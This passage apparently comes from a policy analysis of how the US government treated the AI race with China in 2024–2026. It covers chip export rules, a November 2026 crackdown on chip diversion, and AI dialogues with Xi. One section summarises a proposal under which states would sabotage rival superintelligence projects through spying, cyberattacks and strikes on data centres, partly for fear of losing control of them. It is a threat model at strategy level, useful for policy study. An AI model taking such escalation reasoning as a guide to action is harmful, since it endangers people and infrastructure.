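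Each of these arguments is respectable but depends on when AGI arrives or on what America gets in return, and Trump has not tied the sales to either. His rule is that China may have old chips. In Shenzhen he called the H200 "semi-obsolete". He said he would let China buy Blackwells, the next generation, in "two years or three years", once Nvidia had something better (The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*). That means late 2028 or 2029. Buchanan expected something close to AGI by January 2029, so anyone who agreed with him and feared a Chinese lead would think that a terrible time to sell China better chips. Trump's rule makes sense if the race goes on indefinitely and America can always stay a generation ahead.

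### The crackdown of November 2026

According to Lau and colleagues, Trump's government became much stricter in November 2026, mainly because of a scandal. In their account, Nvidia's Huang resigned on 12 November after admitting to an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. American intelligence officials reportedly suspected her of working for China, which China denies. Lau and colleagues write that Huang returned 11 days later, after Trump and Vance pressed Nvidia's directors to take him back.

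Four days after the resignation, the Commerce Department issued a rule to limit Chinese companies' remote use of restricted chips, which they had been renting in other countries' data centres. Overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies now have 90 days to get an American licence. Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need a licence, unless an American company runs the data centre. The rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies. That could be a large gap, because Alibaba is an online retailer, ByteDance owns TikTok, and both build AI models. Much depends on how officials interpret the exemption.

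The rule is evidence for the security-loss reading because Trump accepted some risk to the trade truce. He was about to meet Xi, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. But he was late to accept that risk. Bessent said the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the trade representative had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed for months, and that "Commerce has the pen" (Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026)). Commerce did not blacklist the company until 23 November.

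Trump may have wanted to act sooner. Reuters' *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China* cites an Axios report that Trump authorised a crackdown on chip diversion three times in 2026 and that Lutnick repeatedly stalled it. If that is right, the loose controls partly reflect Lutnick's views, and Trump's were stricter. But if Trump had thought that losing would be final, he would surely have enforced his order the first time.

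He didn't treat the dispute between his two secretaries as urgent, either. According to AsiaOne, he said as he left for Asia that one of them wanted friendship with China and the other "a blowup", and that both views were "acceptable". That is a strange thing to say about a race in which "whoever wins AI wins", though it would be natural in a dispute about trade policy.

Congress may soon take some decisions about chip sales to China away from the president. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders have agreed to add three chip bills to the defence act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. One would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The others would require tracking of exported chips and press allies to restrict chipmaking machines. The H200 could still be sold to China case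 by case. A year earlier, the White House backed Nvidia's successful effort to keep a milder bill out of that year's act.

### Biden's talks with Xi

The meeting of experts in Geneva in May 2024 lasted one day and ended without a joint statement. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

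Biden got one result from Xi himself when they met in Peru in November 2024. Both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time the two countries had agreed on a limit for AI in war. But the agreement required no change in US policy, because the framework issued with Biden's memorandum three weeks earlier had already ruled out handing that decision to a machine.

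Talks like these do little to show which reading is right. Sullivan argued for dialogue as a way to understand the risks and avoid misperceptions, which is sensible whether a rival threatens a country's markets or its survival. A government's offers in the talks are more informative, particularly offers to slow down or to share something valuable, but Biden made neither.

### "When you're leading, you don't open it up"

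Trump met Xi three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Before the Washington summit, he said he wanted to leave "Super Intelligence" "exactly where it is", and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But that same day, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue of his presidency.

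The summit produced two agreements, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The first is a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The second is a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "under human control" and warned against treating their relationship as a zero-sum contest, according to Business Today's *Trump Xi meet*.

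Trump told reporters afterwards that China wanted to stop America's progress, and that he would rather not "integrate" the two countries' efforts. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said. He put the US lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and said some people put it at two years (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

Trump's refusal to share secrets is consistent with believing that a lead in AGI would be decisive, but it doesn't show that he believed this, because competitors also protect much smaller advantages. The refusal was also narrower than it seemed. In the same quarter, his government was letting Nvidia ship China the hardware that Chinese laboratories needed to catch up.

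In a speech on 10 November, Bessent offered to share a little more. He said the two sides expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Better tests could help Chinese laboratories find and fix faults in their models. They could also stop a dangerous Chinese model from getting loose, which would benefit Americans whichever country was ahead.

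HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China as Trump Meets Xi* cites several people familiar with the talks who said that, a week after Bessent's speech, the incident channel was still not working and senior officials were contacting one another directly. Officials had planned further AI discussions around the Shenzhen summit, in time to meet the November deadline. It is unclear whether they held a separate session of the dialogue there, but the leaders discussed AI on 19 November, and the Chinese account included a promise of greater cooperation on it.

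Bessent said that Trump and Xi's understanding about human involvement in military decisions had nothing to do with the competition. He said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using to break into computers. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, welcomed clear limits on military AI but told VOA that concrete scenarios for how an AI error could start or escalate a war were still lacking. Without such scenarios, the two governments will find it hard to specify which decisions the limits should cover.

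Trump went further than Bessent on 20 November. According to KJZZ, he said that Xi liked the term "super intelligence" too, but that the technology "may be too super", so he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He gave no details. Two months earlier he had dismissed guardrails with China, and the day before he had told Pacific leaders that he opposed any globalist regulation. These positions are compatible if he objects to global rules but not to a deal between the two strongest countries. He was also under pressure at home, where technology outages had just led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

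The importance of the announcement depends on what the guardrails are. If the two countries only agree to keep AI away from terrorists, Trump will have given up nothing. If he accepts limits that slow American labs, that will be strong evidence that he doesn't think a few months could decide the race, or that he has started to worry more about AI itself. His remark that "It may be too super" hints at the second explanation, but it is only one sentence. Such worry would be a large change, because he said in September that he wasn't worried at all about extinction. He next meets Xi in Miami in December.

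### Sabotage and war

"Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a March 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes how states might act if they believed that a lead in AGI would be decisive. Rivals would have reason to sabotage a project close to superintelligence, fearing that its owner would either dominate them or lose control of it. They could start by spying, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil a training run, then openly attack power stations and data centres, and as a last resort bomb them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that governments already deter one another in something like this way and should make the standoff more stable, for instance by telling one another what they would respond to and by building data centres far from cities.

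In the statements quoted so far, no president, adviser or cabinet member endorsed this proposal, threatened a Chinese AI project or named AGI as grounds for war. Sullivan came closest, after leaving office, when he and Tal Feldman wrote that an America with superintelligence would have to decide whether to take steps to stop others from getting it. But he had also told Nathan Labenz that America should not use better AI to force regime change in China. Trump's AI Action Plan called for data centres that could withstand attack by the most capable states, so the administration had at least considered that the United States could be the target.

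Given this silence, America probably has no policy of deterring Chinese AGI by threats, unless it has made them privately. China would have to know about a threat of sabotage to be deterred by it.

But the silence doesn't show that officials think a Chinese lead would be tolerable. By the proposal's own logic, the country that is behind has the most reason to threaten sabotage, and American officials believe they are ahead. The United States also has more to lose if sabotage becomes normal, since American companies own the leading laboratories and many of the largest data centres. No government would announce the early steps, which are spying and covert cyberattacks. And the argument depends on being able to tell when a rival is close, which the proposal's critics at RAND doubt.

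Trump's treatment of Iran shows how he acts when he considers a rival's technology intolerable. In June 2025 he sent bombers against three Iranian nuclear sites, and the September 2026 fact sheet that announced the dialogue on "Super Intelligence" also recorded his agreement with Xi that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon. Unlike Iran, China could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which is reason enough not to bomb its data centres, whatever Trump thinks of AGI. But that risk would not have stopped him from saying that China must never build AGI, and he chose to set up a dialogue instead.
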